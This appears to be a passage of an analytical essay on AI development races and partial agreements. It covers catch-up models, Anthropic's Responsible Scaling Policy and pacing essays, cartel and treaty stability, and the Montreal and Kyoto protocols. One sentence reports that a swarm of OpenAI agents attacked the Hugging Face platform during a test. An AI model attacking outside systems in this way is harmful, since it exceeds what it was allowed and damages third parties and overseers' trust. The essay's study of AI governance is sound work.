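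Two American companies probably come closest to the equal-compute case. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Under Gan's formula for equal compute and no diffusion, a rival three months behind would catch up about 2.6 months after the leader stopped. If the two companies were already level, the catch-up time would be zero.

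### Slowing down without losing the lead

A leader can also slow down instead of stopping. If it advances at a constant speed v, the gap moves towards (v − a)/δ, the size at which the leader and follower advance equally fast. The leader stays ahead if v is at least a, the speed of the follower's own research, because diffusion falls to zero as the gap closes. If v is less than a, the follower eventually overtakes the leader, unless the leader reaches the end of the scale first.

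In the example above, the leader was advancing 16.7 units a month, and the follower's own research adds 3.4. The leader could therefore cut its speed by almost 80 percent and stay ahead indefinitely, but it would lose most of its freedom to stop later. Even at half speed, the gap shrinks towards 37 units and the catch-up time towards 6.8 months.

The margin looks even wider in Gan's full model. A leader at full speed gives half its compute to capability research, but it needs to give only 0.86 percent to stay ahead of the calibrated follower, whose research runs at about 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same level and date. The share can fall this far because quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed. If the leader gives 0.5 percent to capability research and 25 percent to safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

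### Safer at home, more dangerous abroad

A leader that stays ahead doesn't necessarily make the world safer, because its rival's systems can also cause a catastrophe. In Gan's calibration, a leader with no rival has a 75 percent chance of causing one if it develops AI at full speed, which Gan treats as the upper end of a range. Training and using more capable systems are both dangerous, and accumulated safety research reduces both dangers. The follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If both countries race, the global probability of catastrophe is 80 percent.

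The table compares what the leader can do alone while the follower keeps racing. In the first risk column, the danger from both countries ends when either one reaches the top of the scale, for example because it uses its AI to defend against the other's. In the second, each country remains dangerous until it reaches the top itself. The last column gives the shortest catch-up time the leader has at any point.

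| Leader's policy | Global risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Global risk if it doesn't | Shortest catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% | 9.9 months |
| Safety research raised from 5% to 25% of compute, at customers' expense | 57% | 99% | 9.9 months |
| Capability research cut from 50% to 5% of compute, safety research raised to 25% | 41% | 86% | 4.5 months |
| 12-month halt that continues safety research | 29% | 94% | 0 months |
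| Use of older models in research | 87% | 97% | 3.9 months |
| Ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% | 1.5 months |

Under the ceiling, the leader slows down just enough to keep its monthly risk at a fixed level and moves the freed compute into safety research. Its own chance of causing a catastrophe, considered alone, falls from 75 to 65 percent, but the global risk rises from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader mainly near the end, when its systems are most dangerous, and this gives the follower time to reach the same capability with weaker safety. The follower's contribution to the global risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points. A halt at the beginning works much better, because the leader then enters the dangerous stage after an extra year of safety research.

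The ceiling causes harm only if the first arrival ends the danger. Otherwise, the global risk is 99 percent with or without a ceiling. Most of the benefit of a lone halt depends on the same assumption, without which a halt reduces the risk only from 99 to 94 percent. Gan calls this a substantive assumption, not a result of the model. A government that doubts it has reason to doubt both the harm from the ceiling and most of the benefit of a lone halt.

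If a lone leader's arrival would not protect anyone, the leader could still reduce the global risk by halting while the follower improves its safety work. A twelve-month halt lowers the risk from 94 to 62 percent if the follower learns about safety as fast as the leader, and to 47 percent if the follower keeps its slower programme but also adopts half of the leader's safety progress. Without the halt, the risk stays at 94 percent in both cases. A leader that stops alone therefore has a strong reason to share its safety research with the follower, provided that this does not also help the follower advance.

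In these simulations, Gan's follower moves along a fixed path, so it neither relaxes when the leader slows down nor copies the leader. Anthropic's history gives some idea of how real competitors respond.

### How Anthropic's promises became conditional

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The company committed to introducing stricter safeguards if a model passed a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon. It grouped these safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. The second version, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what other developers did.

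When Anthropic (2026) announced the third version of the policy in February 2026, it judged that ASL-3 had proved feasible. To meet the standard, the company had developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers, and it had activated the full set of safeguards for relevant models in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the first version, and some companies had introduced comparable classifiers against biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union had begun to require frontier developers to publish such frameworks.

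The thresholds had worked less well. Anthropic had hoped that when a model crossed one, the evidence would persuade other companies and governments to act. In biology, its models eventually passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies ended, more powerful models were available. Governments had also moved slowly, and some safeguards for higher levels looked impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

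Anthropic was judging its own policy here, including why competitors followed it, but its distinction between what worked and what didn't is still informative. Other companies adopted written frameworks and classifiers, which slow a developer very little. Anthropic itself dropped the unconditional promise to stop if adequate safeguards weren't ready, which was a harder commitment.

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separates measures the company plans to take whatever others do from measures it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic said it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this situation had not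 yet arisen.

### Which promises depend on rivals

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July 8, 2026, has an appendix on competitors. It contains three commitments:

| What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it then promises | Does it promise to delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has, or will very soon have, a highly capable model, and no competitor will have one soon | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
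| Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes, until it can do so |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could introduce at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The commitment for a company in the lead is in effect a promise to use the time before competitors catch up for safety work. The commitment to match careful competitors is conditional cooperation, which can sustain restraint in a stag hunt. Neither applies if even one highly capable competitor is close behind and cannot make a strong argument for safety. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that case, when delay would set it back most. It does say that it would strongly consider pausing in cases the appendix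 doesn't cover, and that it will often lack the information to know whether a case applies.

Both delay commitments also depend on the meaning of "highly capable". In February, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. The July version instead requires either that AI could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that the pace of progress has doubled or is about to, plausibly because of automation. Steady progress wouldn't count, even if it would have been far slower without AI. Because Anthropic can rewrite the definition, competitors have to keep track of changes to it to work out when the company would stop.

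The policy also lets Anthropic justify going ahead partly by a marginal risk analysis, an argument that its own systems add relatively little to the risk that other developers' systems already pose. If the risk across the industry is high and the company relies on this argument, it must publish a comparison with its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must approve the risk report. These procedures make the reasoning visible, but every developer in a race could make the same argument at the same time, and each could be right about its own contribution while the total risk stayed high.

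OpenAI and Google DeepMind have also had policies that let their safeguards depend on what other developers do. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm the release, announce the change, and judge that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and its safeguards must remain stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind wrote in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework that such measures protect society only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection, and that its own adoption may depend on whether others adopt similar measures.

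OpenAI's clause takes effect when a competitor is careless, while Anthropic's delay commitments take effect when competitors are far behind or careful. Both companies are therefore free to continue when a careless and capable competitor is close behind. None of the three has a rule that would reliably make it stop first in a close race.

### Amodei's essays and the six-week delay

In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow frontier AI development, or halt it for a time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must ultimately determine the rules.

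Anthropic's chief executive set out a plan in September. As Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, two developments had made slower progress necessary. AI was increasingly building its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a test. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's.
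2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Only the first step is unilateral. Anthropic committed to it immediately and called on governments to require it of other companies. This step also slows development the least. The steps that would limit the pace of development depend on other companies or other governments.

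Amodei (2026) went somewhat further on November 30 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He said Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, which the White House Accord on Super Intelligence also encouraged across the industry. He proposed legislation that would include speed limits, and described steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for it. One was to delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the delay was meant to secure the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and improve its alignment. No security incident had prompted the delay, and Amodei said he would extend it if necessary.

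Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models. Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that it moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to work such as alignment. As an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using that model for research to improve future models.

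Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. If a company had a three-month lead over a rival with equal compute, six weeks would be more than half the catch-up time. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, instead measured the delay by how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive. The AI Futures Project's model gives a median of only two to three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research, so much of the work that leads to more capable systems continued.

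The 14-day wait would have a greater effect if the company kept it up the whole time AI was taking over AI research. Lifland predicts that it would then delay full automation of that research by a median of about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They say the effect is modest because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. In Gan's simulations, the leader also used older models for research, with a lag of months, and the global risk rose from 80 to 87 percent if the first arrival would have ended the danger. A two-week wait would probably change the risk much less in either direction.

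The critics differ from Amodei mainly on how much time safety research needs. In September he wrote that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks many years are necessary, far more than the American lead over China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour near a cliff in thick fog, when the only safe course is to stop the car. Even under Gan's favourable assumption, a lone country has twelve months, the low end of what Amodei hopes for and a small part of what Lifland wants. A single company with a lead of a few months cannot provide either amount of time.

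With so little time available, the timing of a halt matters. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Gan's results partly support waiting. The leader's best time to halt is at the start if development at full speed would take 18 months, but almost 15 months in if it would take 36. In the 36-month case, even the best halt leaves the global risk at 49 percent.

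### Whether others follow

Since neither the delay nor the wait gains much time directly, the case for them depends on influence. Amodei calls the mechanism a "race to the top". A company publishes safety techniques that others can use, and its detailed accounts of risk help the public oversee the industry. Its good practices also attract talented people, which gives competitors a reason to copy those practices. Amodei asks candidates who accept an offer because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

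A developer that adopts a safeguard alone can show others that it is practical. Before Anthropic introduced ASL-3 protections in May 2025, a competitor could have argued that they would make a model unusable or a company unprofitable. That is harder to argue now that Anthropic has used them and stayed in business. Regulators also benefit, because they can require something that at least one company already does.

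Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment mechanism but raises two problems with the strategy. Candidates who want to join Anthropic may name a practice because they expect the company to like the answer, and competitors may then overestimate the practice's importance. More seriously, a company that stays at the front to influence others also pushes them to develop faster. Mowshowitz thinks that even Anthropic's best practices are badly inadequate, so the rest of the industry speeds up without becoming safe enough. Amodei concedes the tension and writes that a company has more influence when it leads but still has some when it is behind. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead.

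Anthropic argues both that recruits and customers reward careful companies and that a developer loses its influence as soon as it slows down. These arguments conflict, because strong rewards should let the developer keep much of its influence. Both can hold only if they apply to sacrifices of different sizes. A company known for good safeguards may attract recruits who are worth more to it than the safeguards cost, but a company that stopped for a year would probably lose researchers who want to work on the newest models, along with the revenue that pays for its compute.

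The record fits this reading. Competitors published frameworks and built classifiers after Anthropic did, but those steps required little sacrifice. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails on the day of the November essay, but supporting future rules requires much less sacrifice than delaying a model. Evidence that one company slows down because another has made that larger sacrifice would be much more valuable, but a few days were too short for it to emerge.

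A country that stops alone might have more influence than a company that does. Lifland recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume, but as slowly as it could without losing. Without a deal, it would have to end the pause before China caught up, and negotiators who overestimated how much China learns from American laboratories could prolong the pause too much.

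### Measures that can last alone

A developer or country that adopts a safety measure alone can sustain it if it slows development only a little. If the measure uses up part of the adopter's lead, the adopter can sustain it only until rivals catch up, and each repetition uses up more of that lead.

| Measure | Main cost to a lone adopter | How long it can last alone |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators and published risk reports | Staff time and some secrecy | Indefinitely |
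| Classifiers against dangerous requests | Development and operating costs | Indefinitely |
| More compute for safety research, at customers' expense | Revenue | As long as the revenue isn't essential |
| Pause in general releases | Revenue | As long as the revenue isn't essential |
| 14-day wait before using a new model in research | A few weeks of progress in total | While the lead is longer than that |
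| Six-week delay to a training run | Part of the lead | Once or a few times |
| Complete halt until safety catches up | The whole lead | No longer than the catch-up time |
| Security against the most capable states | More than one company can provide | Not without government help |

Safety measures that reduce a developer's revenue are hard to classify because they may also slow it down. In Gan's calibration, a leader that moves compute from its customers to safety research keeps its entire lead, and the global risk falls from 80 to 57 percent if the first arrival ends the danger. But Gan assumes that the leader's compute grows regardless of its revenue. A company has to pay for its chips, so if it gives up enough sales, it will eventually lose speed as well.

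Measures that one company can easily sustain can also be too weak. If the danger comes mainly from what careless competitors build, outside evaluators at one careful company barely reduce it, however long they stay. They may matter more as preparation for agreements to slow down, which one company can't keep alone. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any such commitment.

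## How many members a partial agreement can keep

A partial agreement keeps its members only if it passes the participation test, which depends on how the other members would respond if one left. The actors in the ten-actor example below may be companies or states, while those in the treaties are all states. The numbers from models are illustrations, not forecasts.

### Stability from inside and outside

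The theory began with cartels. *On the stability of collusive price leadership* (d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues, 1983) studied an industry of identical firms, some of which form a cartel. The members sell less to raise the price, and the other firms sell as much as they like at that price. Firms outside the cartel therefore always earn more than members. But a member that leaves makes the cartel smaller, which lowers the price, so it should compare its profit as a member with what it would earn outside the smaller cartel. The higher profit outside therefore need not tempt members to leave and make the cartel unstable, contrary to what the economist George Stigler had argued.

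A cartel is stable if no member would gain by leaving (internal stability) and no outsider would gain by joining (external stability). With a finite number of identical firms, at least one stable size always exists. A cartel that starts with one firm and adds others for as long as the next would gain by joining will reach such a size. When it stops growing, it is externally stable. It is also internally stable, because the last firm to join gained by doing so and would lose by leaving.

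A stable cartel may be very small. In one example, d'Aspremont and colleagues found that three firms was the only stable size in any industry of four or more. With ten firms, their formulas imply that a cartel of three raises its members' profits by 2.3 percent and the outsiders' by 4.7 percent. A cartel of all ten would raise everyone's profits by 33 percent.

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked how many countries would sign a treaty to protect a shared resource when nobody could force them to. He used two models, one in which countries decide once whether to sign and another in which they meet repeatedly and can renegotiate. In both models, treaties achieve little more than no cooperation would when many countries share the resource. Barrett (2003), in *Environment and Statecraft*, concluded that real treaties follow much the same pattern, in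 that a few succeed but most hardly change what states do.

### Ten identical actors

Suppose that ten identical actors are developing AI. If one of them holds back, it loses 3.5, and all ten, including itself, gain 1 each from the lower danger. No actor would hold back alone, because it would lose 3.5 and gain only 1. A coalition holds back only if doing so makes its members jointly better off. If all k members hold back, each gets k − 3.5 and each outsider gets k. The coalition therefore needs at least four members. With fewer, nobody holds back and everyone gets 0.

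| Members | A member gets | By leaving, it would get | An outsider gets | By joining, it would get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9 | – | – |

With four members, the coalition is stable. If one leaves, the other three would have to pay 3.5 each for a benefit of 3, so they stop, and the one that left falls from 0.5 to 0. An outsider that joined would fall from 4 to 1.5. With five or more members, leaving always pays, because the others carry on without the one that left. Four is the only stable size at which anyone holds back. (One or two actors could sign an agreement and do nothing, and no single decision to join or leave would change anyone's payoff.)

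The coalition of four passes the participation test but achieves less than half of the possible gain. Its members get 2 in total and the six outsiders get 24, for a combined 26. If all ten held back, the total would be 65.

The ten could agree to end all restraint if anyone leaves, but the threat would not be credible. If it were, each member would compare 6.5 for staying with 0 for leaving. But after one left, the other nine would get 5.5 each by continuing their restraint and 0 by ending it, so a member that expects them to continue will leave. The threat works with four members only because the remaining three would be better off stopping. In repeated games, patient players can in theory sustain almost any cooperative outcome by threatening punishment. Barrett (1999), in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, objects that this result assumes they cannot renegotiate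 after a breach. If they can, and there are more than two of them, they may be unable to sustain full cooperation.

Larger gains from cooperation don't produce larger coalitions. The stable size is the smallest group for which restraint is worth its cost. If restraint cost 8.5, nine of the ten would join, but full cooperation would give each a net gain of only 1.5. If it cost 1.5, full cooperation would give each a net gain of 8.5, but only two would join. Barrett likewise found that cooperation is often hardest to achieve when there is most to gain from it.

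Restraint in this example is all or nothing, whereas *Climate Clubs* (Nordhaus, 2015) lets coalitions of countries choose how far to cut their greenhouse gas emissions. A larger coalition makes deeper cuts because each cut benefits more members. When a member leaves, the others relax their efforts a little, as *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* also explains, but this is only a mild punishment. The member that left saves the full cost of the cuts it would not have made alone. With identical countries, the only stable coalitions have two or three members, however many countries there are. Ten countries would form five pairs, and the average carbon price would be a fifth of the efficient level.

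### Charging outsiders

Now suppose that a coalition that is holding back also penalizes each outsider by 0.4 for every member the coalition has. The penalty might be lost trade, and for simplicity it doesn't affect the members' own payoffs. An outsider facing k members now gets 0.6k instead of k.

| Members | A member gets | By leaving, it would get | An outsider gets | By joining, it would get |
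|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.5 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 5.4 | – | – |

A coalition of four is still stable, but so is one of all ten. With five or six members, some will leave and no outsider will join, so the coalition shrinks back to four. With seven, the coalition could shrink or grow, because a member would gain 0.1 by leaving and an outsider would gain 0.3 by joining. Once eight have joined, nobody wants to leave and the last two want to join, so the coalition grows to ten on its own.

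The tipping point exists because the charge on non-members grows with membership, while the loss from joining stays the same. An actor that joins gives up 3.5 and gets back 1 from its own restraint, a net loss of 2.5 however many others have joined. By joining, it avoids a charge of 1.6 if there are four members, which is less than that loss, or 3.2 if there are eight, which is more.

The number of members also depends on the size of the charge. Below about 0.28 per member, the coalition couldn't keep all ten actors even if they all joined. Above 0.625, a fifth actor would already want to join a coalition of four, and so would every actor after it. Between those values, the outcome depends on what the actors expect of one another. Barrett argues that deciding whether to hold back is still a prisoner's dilemma, but deciding whether to join a treaty with sanctions is a coordination problem,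 much like the stag hunt.

A minimum participation clause, which brings the treaty into effect only when enough actors have joined, can solve the coordination problem. Suppose the threshold is eight. If six or fewer others sign, an actor's own signature has no effect. If exactly seven others sign, signing raises its payoff from 0 to 4.5. If eight or nine others sign, it still does better by signing, because it avoids the charge. Signing is therefore never worse than refusing and sometimes much better, so an actor doesn't need to trust the others before it signs.

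The threshold has to suit the charge. The treaty would take effect at a size members want to leave if the threshold were five, and any one actor could block it if the threshold were ten. Without a charge, a threshold of eight could bring in eight members at most, because a ninth would get 8 by staying out and 5.5 by joining. It also wouldn't hold the eight for long, because if one left after the treaty took effect, the other seven would still prefer to continue.

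### The Montreal Protocol

The *Montreal Protocol* (1987) had all these features. It limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from skin cancer. Under *Article 16*, its minimum participation clause, the protocol could take effect only after at least eleven ratifications, from parties that together accounted for at least two-thirds of estimated world consumption of these chemicals in 1986. The parties met both conditions by January 1, 1989, the earliest date the clause allowed. If the clause had required only eleven ratifications, eleven minor users could have started a treaty that barely affected the problem. The consumption requirement prevented this without giving every country a veto.

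The protocol also penalized countries that stayed out by banning its parties from trading with them in the restricted chemicals and in products containing them. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* says that as more countries joined, the refrigerant market open to the rest shrank until they had little choice but to join. The negotiators had also planned to extend the ban to products made with the chemicals but not containing them. Experts judged this impractical, and the parties never adopted it.

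A ban on trade usually hurts the countries that impose it as well, so outsiders may doubt that members will go through with it. Barrett argues that the threat of a ban was credible because of leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to countries without the restriction. If members had cut production while trading freely, factories outside the treaty would have supplied their customers. A ban would have prevented this, so members had their own reason to impose one. He writes that the threat was enough and members never had to carry it out.

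Using only a threat against poorer countries would have been hard to defend, since some had little interest in paying to protect the ozone layer. The treaty gave poorer countries easier limits at first, though they eventually had to meet the same limits as rich countries. From 1990, it also paid their costs of compliance through a Multilateral Fund, to which rich countries had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007. Barrett's 1999 paper adds that these payments shift the enforcement problem to rich countries, because the treaty then has to make them pay.

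A treaty's payment rules also affect its stability. Nordhaus gives the example of three regions that can split a gain of 300 by majority vote. Two of them can abandon an equal split and take 110 each, leaving 80 for the third. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and any other division can be overturned in the same way. The Montreal fund avoided such an open contest by basing payments on compliance costs and using the United Nations' existing scale to set contributions.

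According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries took part in 1987, and every member of the United Nations later ratified the protocol. A tipping point would produce such growth, but the growth doesn't prove that the trade restrictions caused it. The ozone problem was also unusually easy to solve. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points to reasonable substitutes for CFCs, a scientific consensus, and benefits that exceeded the costs for most countries. Acting alone would have been worthwhile for some influential states. The equivalent in the ten-actor example would be lowering the cost of restraint below 1, so that nobody needs a treaty to hold back.

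Barrett accepts much of this. Substitutes were cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were the best placed to sell the replacements. But he thinks the treaty made a huge difference and that the problem looks easy mainly in hindsight. Cheap substitutes probably explain why the first large users were willing to act. They are a weaker explanation for why nearly every other country followed, since a country with little to gain from protecting the ozone layer could have gone on making CFCs for export. The trade restrictions and payments addressed that problem directly, but the threat to restrict trade never had to be carried out, so there is little evidence of how many countries it influenced.

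### The Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set industrialised countries a target of cutting their greenhouse gas emissions by about 5 percent on average in 2008–2012. Like the Montreal Protocol, it had a minimum participation clause, but it had no penalty for countries that stayed out. Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* opens by contrasting how the United States responded to the two treaties. Ronald Reagan praised the Senate's unanimous approval of the Montreal Protocol. George W. Bush rejected Kyoto, saying it would seriously harm the economy, and cited a 95–0 Senate vote as proof of a consensus against it.

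Many of the countries that did join had little to do. Developing countries had no limits, and Russia and other former communist countries received more emission permits than they needed. Canada accepted a real limit, but in 2005 its emissions were 30 percent above that limit, and its government gave up on meeting it. The penalty for exceeding a limit was a larger cut in the next period. But a country had to agree to its next limit and could insist on a generous one, so a country that accepted the penalty would, as Barrett points out, in effect be punishing itself.

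The European Community had already tried making its restraint conditional. In 1992 it proposed a tax on carbon and energy, on condition that the other industrialised countries adopted the same one. They refused, and it dropped the tax. Before Kyoto, it offered to cut emissions by 15 percent if the others did, but settled for 8 percent. A conditional offer protects whoever makes it from being the only one to hold back, but the others lose nothing by refusing it.

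Nordhaus tested the Kyoto Protocol in a model of 15 countries and regions. He started with a coalition of the countries that had accepted binding limits and let any group join or leave if every member of the group would gain. Every simulation ended with no cooperation. The actual treaty took effect in 2005 and kept most of its members, probably because it required so little of them.

### What a climate club would need

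Nordhaus then added a tariff on imports from non-members. Members of his climate club keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed level, through a tax or another method. They charge the tariff at the same percentage on all goods from non-members, whether or not the goods caused emissions. The tariff can be simple because it is meant to make countries join.

In his example, the other high-income countries have joined, the United States is deciding whether to join, and the carbon price is $25 per ton of carbon dioxide.

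| Annual effect on the United States, in billions of dollars | Inside the club | Outside the club | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tariff | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
| 4 percent tariff | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Most of the 44.1 comes from tariffs that the United States would levy on countries still outside, and this income disappears if they all join. Even without it, the United States would do better inside (−1.2) than outside (−8.6).

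In all, Nordhaus tried four carbon prices with eleven tariffs, from 0 to 10 percent. With no tariff, no region joined at any price.

| Carbon price per ton | Cut in emissions if all join | Result |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | All join at tariffs of 2 percent or more |
| $25 | 18% | All join at tariffs of 2 percent or more |
| $50 | 36% | A 5 percent tariff secures over 90 percent of the possible gain |
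| $100 | 72% | Even a 10 percent tariff does not bring in everyone |

The strictest club fails because a higher carbon price makes membership more expensive without making a given tariff more costly to outsiders. With fewer members, the tariff also covers less of an outsider's trade, so staying out costs even less. At medium tariffs, a club that required a $100 carbon price achieved a lower average carbon price than one that required $50. A moderate rule with many members can therefore restrain emissions more than a strict rule with few, so the participation and sufficiency tests must be applied together.

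The results depend on no country retaliating. Nordhaus assumes that countries would first amend trade law to permit the tariffs and forbid retaliation, and that a country gains from imposing a small tariff. He also warns of serious dangers to the world trading system. Barrett is more doubtful because more severe trade penalties are less credible, and penalties that outsiders consider unfair may start a trade war. Their disagreement matters most for strict agreements, since mild ones need only small penalties.

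### What changes with AI

Few actors can develop the most advanced AI, so even a small agreement can leave few outsiders. A four-member agreement leaves six outsiders in the ten-actor example, but would leave only one if there were five actors. Gan notes that a pause between the two leading AI powers would involve few players and a large shared stake, both of which favour cooperation between rivals.

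The actors are also unequal, so who joins matters more than how many do. If one actor's restraint gave everyone a benefit of 3 instead of 1 for the same sacrifice, that actor and a single partner could sustain an agreement that would otherwise need four members. A participation clause for AI could follow the Montreal Protocol's example and count members' shares of the world's advanced chips as well as signatures. Inequality can also make the weaker side harder to satisfy, because a pause preserves the leader's advantage. In Gan's two-country example, if the countries would share control equally, each gains 0.7 more from an unanswered breakout than from mutual restraint. If the leader would get 55 percent of control, that difference rises to 0.88 for the follower and falls to 0.52 for the leader.

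Rivalry makes small coalitions harder to sustain. An AI developer outside a pause may overtake the members or take their customers, whereas a country that stayed out of Kyoto did not gain power over the members by doing so. Suppose that each outsider lowers every restrained member's payoff by 0.5. Four members facing six outsiders would then get −2.5 each. Restraint would benefit members only in a group of six or more, and six would be the only stable size, so the agreement would need more members before it could start.

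Large coalitions have a different weakness, which is that a member may leave to gain a lead over the others. With a charge of 0.4 per member, an actor that leaves a coalition of ten sees its payoff fall from 6.5 to 5.4, so it will leave if the lead is worth more than 1.1. To deter it from leaving for a lead worth 2, the members would have to raise the charge to at least 0.5. If the lead is decisive, any charge that takes years to hurt may fail, because by then the actor that left may be strong enough to ignore it. The Montreal restrictions did not have to work that quickly.

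Secrecy weakens another result from research on treaties. Barrett argued that a treaty that can deter countries from staying out can also deter members from cheating without stronger penalties, because the worst a cheat can do is behave like a non-member. When Russia threatened to break the Montreal rules, the other parties hinted at trade restrictions, and that was enough. With AI, a cheat can do better than an open non-member, because secrecy delays the others' response.

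AI also lacks an obvious counterpart to the cheap substitutes for CFCs. A chemical company could stop making CFCs and sell the substitutes to the same customers, but a laboratory that stops training more capable models may have nothing comparable to sell. The closest parallel is probably a rule that requires safeguards, since a company that already has good ones could gain when its competitors have to match them.

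It's less clear whether restraint by members would speed outsiders up or slow them down. Outsiders might attract the researchers, investment and chips that members no longer used, much as production moves to countries outside an environmental treaty. But they would have less to learn from members. If this leakage cancelled a fifth of the benefit of each member's restraint, the stable coalition in the original example would grow from four to five. If outsiders learning less added a fifth to the benefit, the coalition would shrink to three.

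If followers depend on the leader as heavily as Gan infers, reduced diffusion could be the stronger effect. This effect would be weaker if another advanced developer stayed outside, because the other outsiders could learn from that developer instead. The most advanced actors are therefore the most important to recruit, and their departure would do the most damage.

Leakage would at least give members a stronger motive to act against outsiders, as it did under the Montreal Protocol. Members of an AI agreement who feared being overtaken would have their own reasons to deny outsiders chips, even if they lost sales by doing so.

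## How members can limit those who stay outside

A coalition that can keep its members still has to deal with the states that never joined. It can deny them what they need, pay them to hold back, or stop them by force. The actors in this section are states, which are responsible for the companies and researchers on their territory. The numbers from models and worked examples are again only illustrations.

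### What outsiders can undo

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, wants states to halt work towards artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. MIRI's *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?* (2025) lists ways in which states that refuse to halt could weaken an agreement among those that halt. The main ones could make the agreement fail different tests.

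| What outsiders do | How it weakens the agreement | Test at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Catch up and keep going | Restraint delays the danger but doesn't prevent it | Sufficiency |
| Host research that members ban at home | Members can cheat abroad, and the others know it | Compliance |
| Attract researchers | A weak programme gains skills it lacked | Sufficiency |
| Sell AI services without paying for safety | Firms in member states lose customers and lobby against the agreement | Participation |
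| Need constant watching | Members pay for the monitoring, which is hardest on small countries | Participation |

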